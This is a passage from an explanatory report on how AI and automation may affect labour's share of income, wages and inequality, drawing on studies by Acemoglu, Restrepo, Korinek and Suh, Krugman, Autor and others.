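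The memo also exaggerates these workers' share of consumer spending. It assumes that the top tenth of earners account for half of the total, according to *Fictional 2028 AI memo imagines mass layoffs and stablecoin adoption*, a summary of the memo. This is close to the Moody's estimate, but the true share is probably between a quarter and a third. If one in five of these households lost its main salary and cut its spending by 40 percent, total consumer spending would fall by 4 percent under the memo's assumption, or by 2.4 percent if the group's share were 30 percent.

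Even a 2.4 percent drop in consumer spending would be serious. A 35 percent stock market crash would have about the same effect if households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost. The memo describes both layoffs and a 38 percent crash. At the same rate, that crash would reduce spending by another 2.5 percent, so the total drop would be almost 5 percent before any restaurants laid off staff. That would be a deep recession. Citrini and Shah are right that layoffs among high earners could start one, but they don't show why it would keep making itself worse if the authorities responded.

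The weakest part of Citrini and Shah's timetable is its speed. They have unemployment reaching 10 percent in a little over two years. Dario Amodei warned that AI could push it to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR also describes a milder version of the loop, in which cautious employers and nervous consumers slow growth without causing a collapse.

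The S&P 500 set a record in October 2026, as it did in the memo, and by November 17 it was about 5 percent below its recent high, according to Marketplace. This is weak evidence for the memo's story, because investors can also sell AI shares when they doubt that AI companies will ever earn enough, which is almost the opposite of what the memo describes.

### If most people can't afford to buy anything

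People often object to the idea of a permanent underclass by asking who would buy what companies sell. They argue that if machines did all the work and nobody earned wages, companies would have no customers and their owners would be ruined too. The owners would therefore have to keep wages up or share the profits for their own good.

Ordinary shoppers are not the only possible customers, which is a problem for this argument. Imagine a country where workers spend all their wages, and owners spend their profits on themselves and on building new machines. At first the country has no government and produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Many years later, machines do nearly all the work, output has doubled to 200, and wages have fallen to 10. A government now taxes profits and spends the money on soldiers, laboratories and roads.

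| | Before automation | During a fast transition | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the country could produce | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Workers buy | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Owners buy for themselves | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Owners spend on new machines | 20 | 35 | 100 |
| Government buys | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total sales | 100 | 90 | 200 |

After automation, everything the country produces still has a buyer. Workers buy a twentieth of it, down from three-fifths, and they are much poorer in absolute terms. Yet the owners' profits have risen from 40 to 190, or 160 after tax. The factories that made cheap clothes have closed, and others make yachts, private clinics, rockets and more machines.

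Some owners would lose. A supermarket chain can't easily switch to selling luxury goods, so its shareholders might want the government to give poor people money to shop with. But the chain would have little reason to keep paying its own staff. If it replaced 10,000 cashiers who earned $35,000 each, it would save $350 million a year, less the cost of the machines. If the cashiers had spent a tenth of their pay in its shops, it would lose at most $35 million of sales, and much less in profit. Each company gains from cutting its own wage bill, even if the cuts together reduce every company's sales.

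Investment is the least certain source of demand in the example. According to the finance researchers Wachter and Wachter, Amodei has envisioned the AI industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Even $2 trillion would equal about 9 percent of current American consumer spending. But companies build data centres because they expect to sell AI to other businesses, and many of those businesses sell to ordinary households. If those households stopped buying, much of this investment would end.

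Investment could permanently replace mass consumption only if the owners wanted what the machines eventually produced. They might want longer lives, bigger estates, space travel or military power, and these wants have no obvious limit. If they did run out of things to buy and projects worth funding, sales would fall short and the economy would stagnate. The government could then buy more itself or give people money to spend. Either would keep the factories busy, but only giving people money would make most of them better off.

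A fast transition is more dangerous for the owners than the final state. In the middle column of the table, wages have halved before the owners have found enough new projects. New power stations take years to build, and owners whose profits have just jumped take time to increase their own spending. The country could produce 120 but buyers want only 90, so firms leave a quarter of their capacity idle. Even with better machines, output is lower than before automation began.

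Such a slump might not end quickly. EPI argues that the United States dealt with the 2008 financial crisis fairly fast, but that growth and the job market stayed weak through the 2010s because governments cut spending when they should have supported demand.

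## Is AI already shifting income from workers to owners?

American workers receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. AI is probably responsible for only a small part of the decline since 2000, because about two-thirds of that decline had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. The share has fallen faster since 2024, partly because of higher oil prices and possibly also because of AI. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do, but this group is too small to change the national share much.

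### A record low

The official labour share, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports, and about 65 percent in the early 1950s. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.6 percent (a little less than one percentage point) lower than a year earlier.

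A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. Workers' share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The United States is on course for its first year below half since 1929. This share is lower than the official one partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

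The labour share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what people produce in an hour, so it can fall even while pay rises. If workers still received 63.9 percent of output, as they did in 2000, they would earn 21 percent more per hour at today's level of output.

The labour share fell by 0.8 points in the second quarter of 2026, but AI can't have caused much of that by making workers more productive. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), while pay grew by 2.6 percent before inflation, so pay kept up with productivity. The value of an hour's output rose mostly because prices went up. Oil pushed up prices much faster than pay rose, and real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent.

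Workers' share of income has fallen 11.1 percentage points since 2000, and about 7.5 of those points had been lost by 2017. This estimate combines two official figures for the third quarter of 2025. The share was 53.8 percent, according to Fortune (2026), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an index that sets the 2017 share at 100, stood at 95.3. The 2017 share was therefore about 56.4 percent. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline.

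Short-term movements are harder to interpret. In the same index, the share rose by about half a point in early 2025 and then fell 1.4 points by the autumn. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the latest fall at least partly to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind it mostly predate AI. According to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), he points to a decade of earlier automation, capital spending and slower hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic.

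### What counts as pay?

Economists disagree about how far the labour share has fallen, because it isn't always clear which income comes from work. A self-employed plumber might make $90,000 a year using her own van and tools. Government statisticians assume she earns the same hourly pay as an employee, perhaps $35. If she works 2,000 hours, they count $70,000 as pay and $20,000 as income from capital. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) found that this assumption accounted for about a third of the decline in the official figures up to then.

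Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, matters more for AI. The official share is pay divided by total output, including the part firms must set aside to replace old equipment, which nobody can spend. Suppose a country produces 100, pays workers 54 and loses 15 to depreciation. Workers get 54 percent of total output, or 63.5 percent of the 85 left after depreciation. If firms then buy more short-lived computer chips, depreciation might rise to 18 and pay fall to 52. Workers' share of total output falls to 52 percent, but their share of what is left after depreciation barely changes, at 63.4 percent. AI companies have bought so many chips that this could explain some of the recent fall in the official share.

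Pay in shares causes a different problem. An engineer might receive $100,000 of shares and sell them years later for $1 million. The official figures can count the first $100,000 as pay, but the later gain of $900,000 is not part of national income. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2021) estimated that properly counting pay in shares removes more than half of the fall in the labour share since the 1980s. If this is right, much of the income that seems to have shifted from workers to owners went to highly paid workers who became owners, and none of it to cashiers or nurses.

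These corrections overlap, so economists can't simply add them up. Each makes the long decline smaller than 11 points, but none is evidence that ordinary workers have done better than the official figures suggest.

### When machines take over tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a widely used model of how machines lower the labour share. They think of production as a long list of tasks. To make a loan, a bank has to collect documents, check incomes, judge the risk and talk to the customer. For each task it uses a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do, weighted by value. If *s* is that share, then

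hourly pay = *s* × output per hour

Automation lowers *s*, which economists call the displacement effect, but it also raises output per hour, which they call the productivity effect. If *s* falls from 60 to 54 percent, pay falls unless output per hour rises by more than 11 percent. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker takes just as many tasks as a far more productive one, but adds much less to output, so it poses the greater risk to workers' pay. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

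New tasks for people push *s* back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks added about as much back. By their estimates, automation reduced demand by 0.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017 and new tasks restored only half of that, so the net effect was that demand for labour fell for three decades before people used chatbots at work.

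The economists infer what happens to tasks from changes in each industry's labour share that prices and the mix of industries don't explain. If a company pays less because its union has collapsed or it has bought its main competitor, their method could count that as automation.

AI could change *s* in either direction. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes a distinction that Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson make between tools that replace people and "pro-worker" tools that make human skills more valuable. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators. The blog's author kept his job when journals went online, and he could check far more articles than when he had to walk to the library.

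### When wealth earns more

The task model divides income between work and capital, but it doesn't explain why some owners become much richer than others. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) extends the model to individual fortunes.

They start from the observation that fortunes don't last forever. Businesses fail, heirs spend their inheritance and some people die without leaving anything. In the model a fraction of households lose all their wealth each year and start again with only their wages. When automation makes firms want more capital, somebody has to build up more wealth despite this risk, and people do so only if wealth earns a higher return. In the long run,

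*r* − *ρ* = *p* × *σ* × *α*

Here *r* is the return on wealth, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *p* is the fraction of households that lose their wealth each year, *σ* is people's reluctance to postpone spending, and *α* is the capital share after depreciation. If *p* is 4 percent and *σ* is 2, a rise in *α* from 25 to 35 percent widens the gap between *r* and *ρ* from 2 to 2.8 percentage points.

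This effect compounds over time. In this example, the wealth of a household that avoids disaster, including the value of its future wages, grows by 1 percent a year before automation and 1.4 percent after. Over 50 years, that wealth would grow by about 64 percent at the first rate and double at the second. The luckiest families therefore pull further ahead, even of other rich families.

Higher returns on capital also hurt wages. When capital is more expensive, firms invest less, so output rises less and workers gain less. Standard growth models predict higher wages because they assume that savers eventually supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return.

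Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth in the United States has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. In a version of their model with risky investments, automating routine jobs raises their measure of inequality among top incomes from 0.54 to 0.65. This means that the income needed to enter the top 0.1 percent rises from about 3.5 times to about 4.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1 percent. The increase in the measure is about three-quarters of the one that Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated from the data.

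Three-quarters is probably too high an estimate of automation's share. The researchers choose the amount of automation in the model so that it reproduces the fall in the labour share since 1980. If weaker unions or less competition caused part of that fall, the estimate wrongly includes their effects. The study also predates the AI boom and concerns software and equipment that replaced routine work. Still, the mechanism would work the same way for AI, and it doesn't depend on mass unemployment.

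### Data centres instead of houses

AI could also hold down wages even if it couldn't do anyone's job. Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the boom diverts investment to data centres from factories, office buildings and warehouses, which create far more jobs for the same money. He expects wages to grow more slowly, or conceivably to fall after inflation, but he doesn't expect mass unemployment.

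The diversion works mainly through interest rates. When nearly everyone who wants a job has one, the economy has few idle resources, and companies that want to build compete for the same savings. Long-term interest rates rise until some borrowers give up. Krugman (2026) explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* that these borrowers are mostly outside AI, because chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of the cost of owning them.

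For example, a $1 million building that lasts 40 years loses $25,000 of value a year. At an interest rate of 4 percent, its owner also pays $40,000 in interest, for a total annual cost of $65,000. If the rate goes up to 6 percent, that cost rises 31 percent, to $85,000. Chips that cost the same but last four years lose $250,000 of value a year, so the higher rate raises their annual cost by only 7 percent, from $290,000 to $310,000. When rates rise, a housebuilder might well cancel a project while a cloud company would go ahead with its own. Data centres also use scarce electricity and have driven up chip prices for carmakers and computer manufacturers.

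Krugman's evidence is that technology investment has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023 while all other business investment has fallen. During the internet boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, but foreigners were lending America large sums then, and no comparable inflow has supported investment this time.

The timing fits crowding out, but offices have also been hard to let since people began working from home, and factory building was unusually high in 2023 because of government subsidies. Crowding out is still probably happening, because the boom also raises interest rates and holds back housing in the Federal Reserve model that Furman used. The effect on wages is much less certain. Krugman infers it from how few people data centres employ, but building them takes many electricians. In early December, International Business Times reported that weekly claims for unemployment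 benefit had fallen to their lowest in decades. That doesn't contradict a forecast about wages, but it gives no sign that employers want fewer workers overall.

If Krugman is right, this effect is also the easiest of the three to reverse, because investment would move back to houses and factories once the building boom ended. A bank that had learned to process loans with AI would keep using it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

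The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, which pays about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for millions of people up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or do, and compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in other occupations. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers have no comparable gap.

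A summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds details that make AI a plausible cause. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The losses are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Young people have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice.

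The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they found a 16 percent relative decline after allowing for changes at each employer, but with improved data the result of that calculation depends more on technical choices. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

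The decline among young workers has at least been persistent. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP Research, reports that their employment in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Across all ages, employment grew by 0.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and 1.1 percent in the least exposed jobs.

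Other studies have found different results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which runs the dashboard with ADP, summarises two of them. Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT came out, although some of that decline may have started earlier.

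Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab look at the whole workforce instead, using monthly government data to track how fast the mix of occupations is changing. They compare that pace with the pace of change as personal computers and the internet spread. Their first report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before people used AI widely at work. It also found no visible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The researchers had still found none by June 2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

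The Yale and ADP findings can both be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small group. Suppose they would normally make up 3 percent of all employees and earn two-thirds of average pay, and so receive 2 percent of total pay. A 19 percent shortfall in their employment would remove about 0.4 percent of total pay. Even if none of them found other work and output stayed the same, the labour share would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The actual fall in the year to mid-2026 was about one percentage point.

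AI companies' profits could lower the labour share more than job losses do. American businesses outside farming produce roughly $25 trillion a year. If chipmakers and cloud companies added $200 billion of profit with hardly any extra staff, the labour share would fall by about 0.4 points, even if no worker lost a job or took a pay cut. Payroll data would not show this change. A fall of this kind does workers fairly little harm, as long as the profits come from new production and not from their pay.

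### Can AI narrow the pay gap?

In several experiments, AI has helped the weakest workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents already knew.

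Noy and Zhang (2023) found a similar pattern when they gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 percent less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18 percent better, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

If employers pay people roughly according to what they produce, AI should reduce differences in pay within an occupation. But a company whose customer support agents solve 15 percent more problems needs only 87 people to do the work of 100, unless customers ask for more help. A new agent who keeps her job may get a raise, while an equally capable applicant never gets an interview. This may be how AI can help beginners at work while employers hire fewer of them. A comparison of wages among people with jobs would include the raise but miss the drop in hiring.

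Narrower pay gaps could also come with wider wealth gaps. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines this with a task model and data on individual households. Earlier automation mostly replaced workers with low or middling pay. AI can do more of the work of highly paid professionals, so it may reduce their wages relative to everyone else's. But they also own much more capital, so they gain when its return rises. Companies save the most by automating highly paid work, so they adopt more AI there, which raises returns further.

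Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 and has $2 million invested at 5 percent, while a cleaner earns $30,000 and has no savings. If AI cuts the lawyer's pay to $170,000 and raises the return to 6 percent, her pay drops from 6.7 times the cleaner's to 5.7 times. But her investments now bring in $120,000 a year instead of $100,000, and they will grow faster if she reinvests that income. A young lawyer with student debt and no investments takes the same pay cut without any investment income to offset it.

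The IMF economists note that AI may instead make professionals more productive, which would raise their pay and widen the wage gap as well. In their model, owners gain more when companies can choose how much AI to use than when the amount is fixed. If AI narrowed the wage gap, a government that looked only at wages could conclude that the country was becoming more equal while its wealth was becoming more concentrated.

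## What would happen to wages if machines could do almost all work?

If machines could do almost all work, labour's share of national income would probably fall close to zero. Wages themselves could keep rising, stop growing or collapse. The outcome depends mainly on whether people build machines as fast as machines learn new tasks, and on whether land and energy become scarce. Most people could probably still earn something by working, but perhaps not enough to live on.

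### A small share of a much larger income

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily firms can replace workers with capital. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 2 percent more capital per worker, σ is 2. A standard production function with this elasticity is

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. If workers and owners each receive what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, then

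capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the labour share falls towards zero as capital accumulates. When σ is below 1, labour becomes the scarce input and its share rises towards 100 percent. When σ equals 1, the shares stay constant.

The table shows what happens if capital grows a hundredfold, the number of workers stays the same and labour starts with 60 percent of income.

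| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 99% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 60% | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 13% | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | 1.5% | unchanged |

Pay doesn't fall in any row. Workers do better with an elasticity of 2 than with 0.5, even though they get a far smaller share of income.

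Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 2,000 while labour's share drops from 60 to 5 percent, total pay rises from 60 to 100, or by two-thirds. Total pay would fall only if labour's share dropped below 3 percent.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, notes that the labour share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. It compares workers with Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but are still richer than they would be if they were the only people on Earth.

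### The race to build machines

The table is based on the assumption that people build more machines but the machines can't do any new tasks. Automation lets machines take over new tasks, which can reduce pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models automation up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do.

In one economic model, work consists of tiny tasks ranked by how much computation a machine needs for each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. Only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds up the others.

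Suppose production takes 100 equally important tasks, and a country has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 400 more. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of 8 workers, while each of the other 50 gets only 2 people. The human tasks limit production, so an extra worker is very valuable. When machines can do 80 tasks, every task gets the equivalent of 5 workers. When they can do 90, the last ten tasks need only 50 people, and the other 50 workers have to take jobs that machines can also do. Employers won't pay them more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Because these workers could also do the last ten tasks, competition pushes pay there down to the same level.

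Pay can therefore collapse while a tenth of all tasks still need a person. Building more machines delays the collapse. If the machines could do the work of 900 people, labour would stay scarce until they could do 90 percent of the tasks. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk published on the forum LessWrong, attributes two centuries of rising living standards to this scarcity of labour, which arose because the stock of machines grew faster than the population.

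Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race, each starting with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keeps growing, roughly in line with output at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Disappear within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
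| Aggressive AGI | Disappear within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

With the model's starting values, the collapse in wages cuts a worker's pay by 64 percent, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Meanwhile, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year in the AGI scenarios.

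Machines could run out of tasks to learn only if human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think it may, because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If it does, wages eventually collapse, no matter how much people save and invest.

If harder tasks always remain, what happens to wages depends on how fast machines take those tasks over. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent. Both figures assume that a machine produces half its own value in a year. If it produced only 30 percent, wages would stop growing once machines took over 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

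The simulations also hold general technology constant. If AI does scientific research as well, it can make both people and machines more productive, and wages can start rising again after a collapse. This is the paper's most hopeful result, but Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to eventually slow this growth too.

Average wages can also hide a growing gap between workers. When workers differ in skill, machines overtake some of them earlier than others. The shrinking group with the skills that are hardest to automate may earn more and more, while everyone else is paid no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

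### The cost of replacing a worker

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the earlier task model with Acemoglu and now also advises Anthropic, studies where pay ends up in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that enough computing power can reproduce any kind of work, including physical work and a therapist's empathy. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive. These assumptions put a ceiling on pay:

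maximum pay = A × α

Here α is the computing power needed to do a person's work, and A is what each unit of computing power can earn. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes computing power that could earn $25 elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than $25 an hour. She can still find work, because hiring her frees that computing power for something else.

Better software lowers this ceiling when it makes machines improve faster at a worker's job than at other work. If every kind of work needs half as much computing power as before, each unit of computing power produces twice as much, so α halves, A doubles and the ceiling stays the same. If only translation needs half as much, the ceiling on a translator's pay falls by about half.

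Some jobs might never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and national security are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work might still be done only by people. Their wages can't exceed the cost of automating that work, because employers would then use machines instead.

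The labour share vanishes because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^28 for everyone on Earth. All the world's computers could perform about 10^21 by a 2023 estimate, but might eventually reach 10^54. People's share of total computing power would fall below 1 percent once computers reached about 10^30, a billion times the 2023 level, so labour's share could take a long time to disappear.

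Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers' total pay is higher than it was before AGI. In principle, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would not be using its workers efficiently, which competitive markets rule out. Total pay therefore can't be lower than before.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but Restrepo's model starts from an economy with no computing power, where workers produce everything without machines, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with a lot of machinery, which makes them scarce and well paid. When their pay collapses, it falls to what they could earn without machines, so it doesn't break Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds for today's workers, because their pay already depends on a great deal of equipment.

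Wages during the transition also depend on what delays automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay for the people whose work it automates. Restrepo's results also change if some essential work can never be automated. The people who do that work would remain a bottleneck, and their pay could grow with the economy.

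### Comparative advantage

People often argue that workers will always have something to trade, even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. In the time each takes to clean a room, the machine could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. It therefore makes sense for the machine to write and the person to clean.

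Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about Restrepo's paper. The podcast compares people to ants, which might still have something to offer a far more capable trading partner whose time is valuable.

The argument shows that a person can find work, but not that the work pays well. Once there are enough machines that some clean rooms too, a person earns no more for a room than a machine does. If a machine rents for $50 an hour and cleans ten rooms in that time, each room costs $5, so someone who cleans one room an hour earns $5 an hour.

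### Work that machines do badly

Machines may keep struggling with some tasks for a long time. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) expects the jobs of therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future. Many office jobs also include tasks that are hard to separate from the rest. A financial manager could have AI build a financial model but may still want an analyst who can explain its assumptions.

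Test results show how uneven AI's abilities were in early 2026. In March, the best system tested met a human standard on only 4.17 percent of a set of freelance projects that would take a person several days. In the same month, expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as good as or better than professionals on 83 percent of another set of work tasks. Newer models have come out since then, so neither figure is a safe guide to what machines will do poorly in a few years.

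Pay also depends on which tasks machines take over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two office jobs that computers changed over about 40 years. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left the difficult ones, so fewer people qualified for the job. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' more skilled tasks, so more people could do that job, and wages fell by 13 percent while employment rose by 175 percent.

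Autor and Thompson find that, across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose where the remaining work required more expertise. Pay could fall even in manual and caring jobs that AI can't do if many former office workers competed for them.

New kinds of work may replace the work lost to machines. Government statisticians didn't recognise web design as an occupation before 1990 or data science before 2018. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is only a fixed amount of expertise for people to acquire, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy".

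Korinek and Suh think new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves choosing a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines can do all of these, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. This seriously weakens arguments from history. Earlier machines could do only some of what people could, so the new occupations that followed are good evidence that partial automation leaves work for people, but little evidence of what full automation would do.

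Autor and Thompson consider a future in which human expertise loses its economic value. Even if new work appears, it usually goes to people other than those who lost their jobs. They note that working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising during the Industrial Revolution.

### Demand for human service

People might pay for a human performer or waiter even if a robot could do the job equally well. Forethought shows that a mild preference of this kind could, in theory, keep the labour share high. Its example measures a person's satisfaction as

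u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Someone with one unit of machine-made goods gains 2.3 from a second unit, while someone who already has five gains only 0.04 from a sixth. A first unit of human service is worth 0.63 to either of them. Poor people therefore buy machine-made goods first, but people with warehouses full of them would rather buy a concert ticket. As machines multiply, nearly all spending eventually goes to human services, and the labour share rises towards 100 percent.

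Forethought doubts that this will happen. People could spend on other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches. Companies and governments could keep spending on machines to outdo one another, as they do in marketing and war. Some people might always want to buy extra years of life.

Human service also takes up the customer's time. If an hour of machine-made entertainment gives someone three times as much pleasure as an hour at a concert, they won't go to the concert even if it is free. Some people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

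Even if demand for human service stays strong, a few famous performers could get most of the money. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and pay in the sector is less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Demand for human company could well support many jobs during a transition, but it seems unlikely to replace most of today's wages in the long run.

### Jobs reserved by law

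Governments can also forbid machines from doing certain work. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance already limit what AI may do. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If enough work is protected, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing.

They calculate how much output a country would lose if its government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the scenario where machines could do everything within 20 years, the government would start slowing automation around year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced. Workers would still get richer, but the country as a whole would be vastly poorer than if it had automated fully.

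Such laws could also become hard to defend. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, defendants might demand them. Restrictions are therefore more promising as a way to slow the transition than as a permanent source of income, though voters might give up a lot to keep human judges.

### When rent rises faster than pay

A shortage of land, energy or minerals is the most serious threat to the optimistic results, because both people and machines need them. For example, a tenant's pay could rise while their rent rises faster.

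Suppose a family earns $4,000 a month and spends half of it on rent, food and energy. Its pay doubles to $8,000, but competition from data centres and solar farms raises the cost of those necessities from $2,000 to $10,000. The family can no longer afford what it used to buy, even if everything else is free.

Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model. Each new machine then adds less output than the last, and people eventually stop building more of them. Automation continues, so it outpaces the growth in the number of machines even if some tasks always require people. When minerals receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Under their assumptions about saving and depreciation, wages eventually settle at 0.14, compared with 0.5 after a collapse in the model without minerals.

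Scarcity of land and energy also invalidates Restrepo's guarantee, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for both. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI should help increase the supply of both, and he argues that total income from wages and land would still rise. That would help a family that owns its farm, but a family that rents could lose all its wage gains to higher rents.

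### Where economists disagree

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps, which disagree about how fast AI will spread through workplaces and how many new jobs it will create.

| Camp | People Tawil places in it | When AI can reliably do many work tasks | Creation of new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Anton Korinek, Dario Amodei | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak |
| Patient | Daron Acemoglu, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | More than 10 years | Moderate |
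| Excited | David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson, Marc Andreessen | Views vary | Strong |

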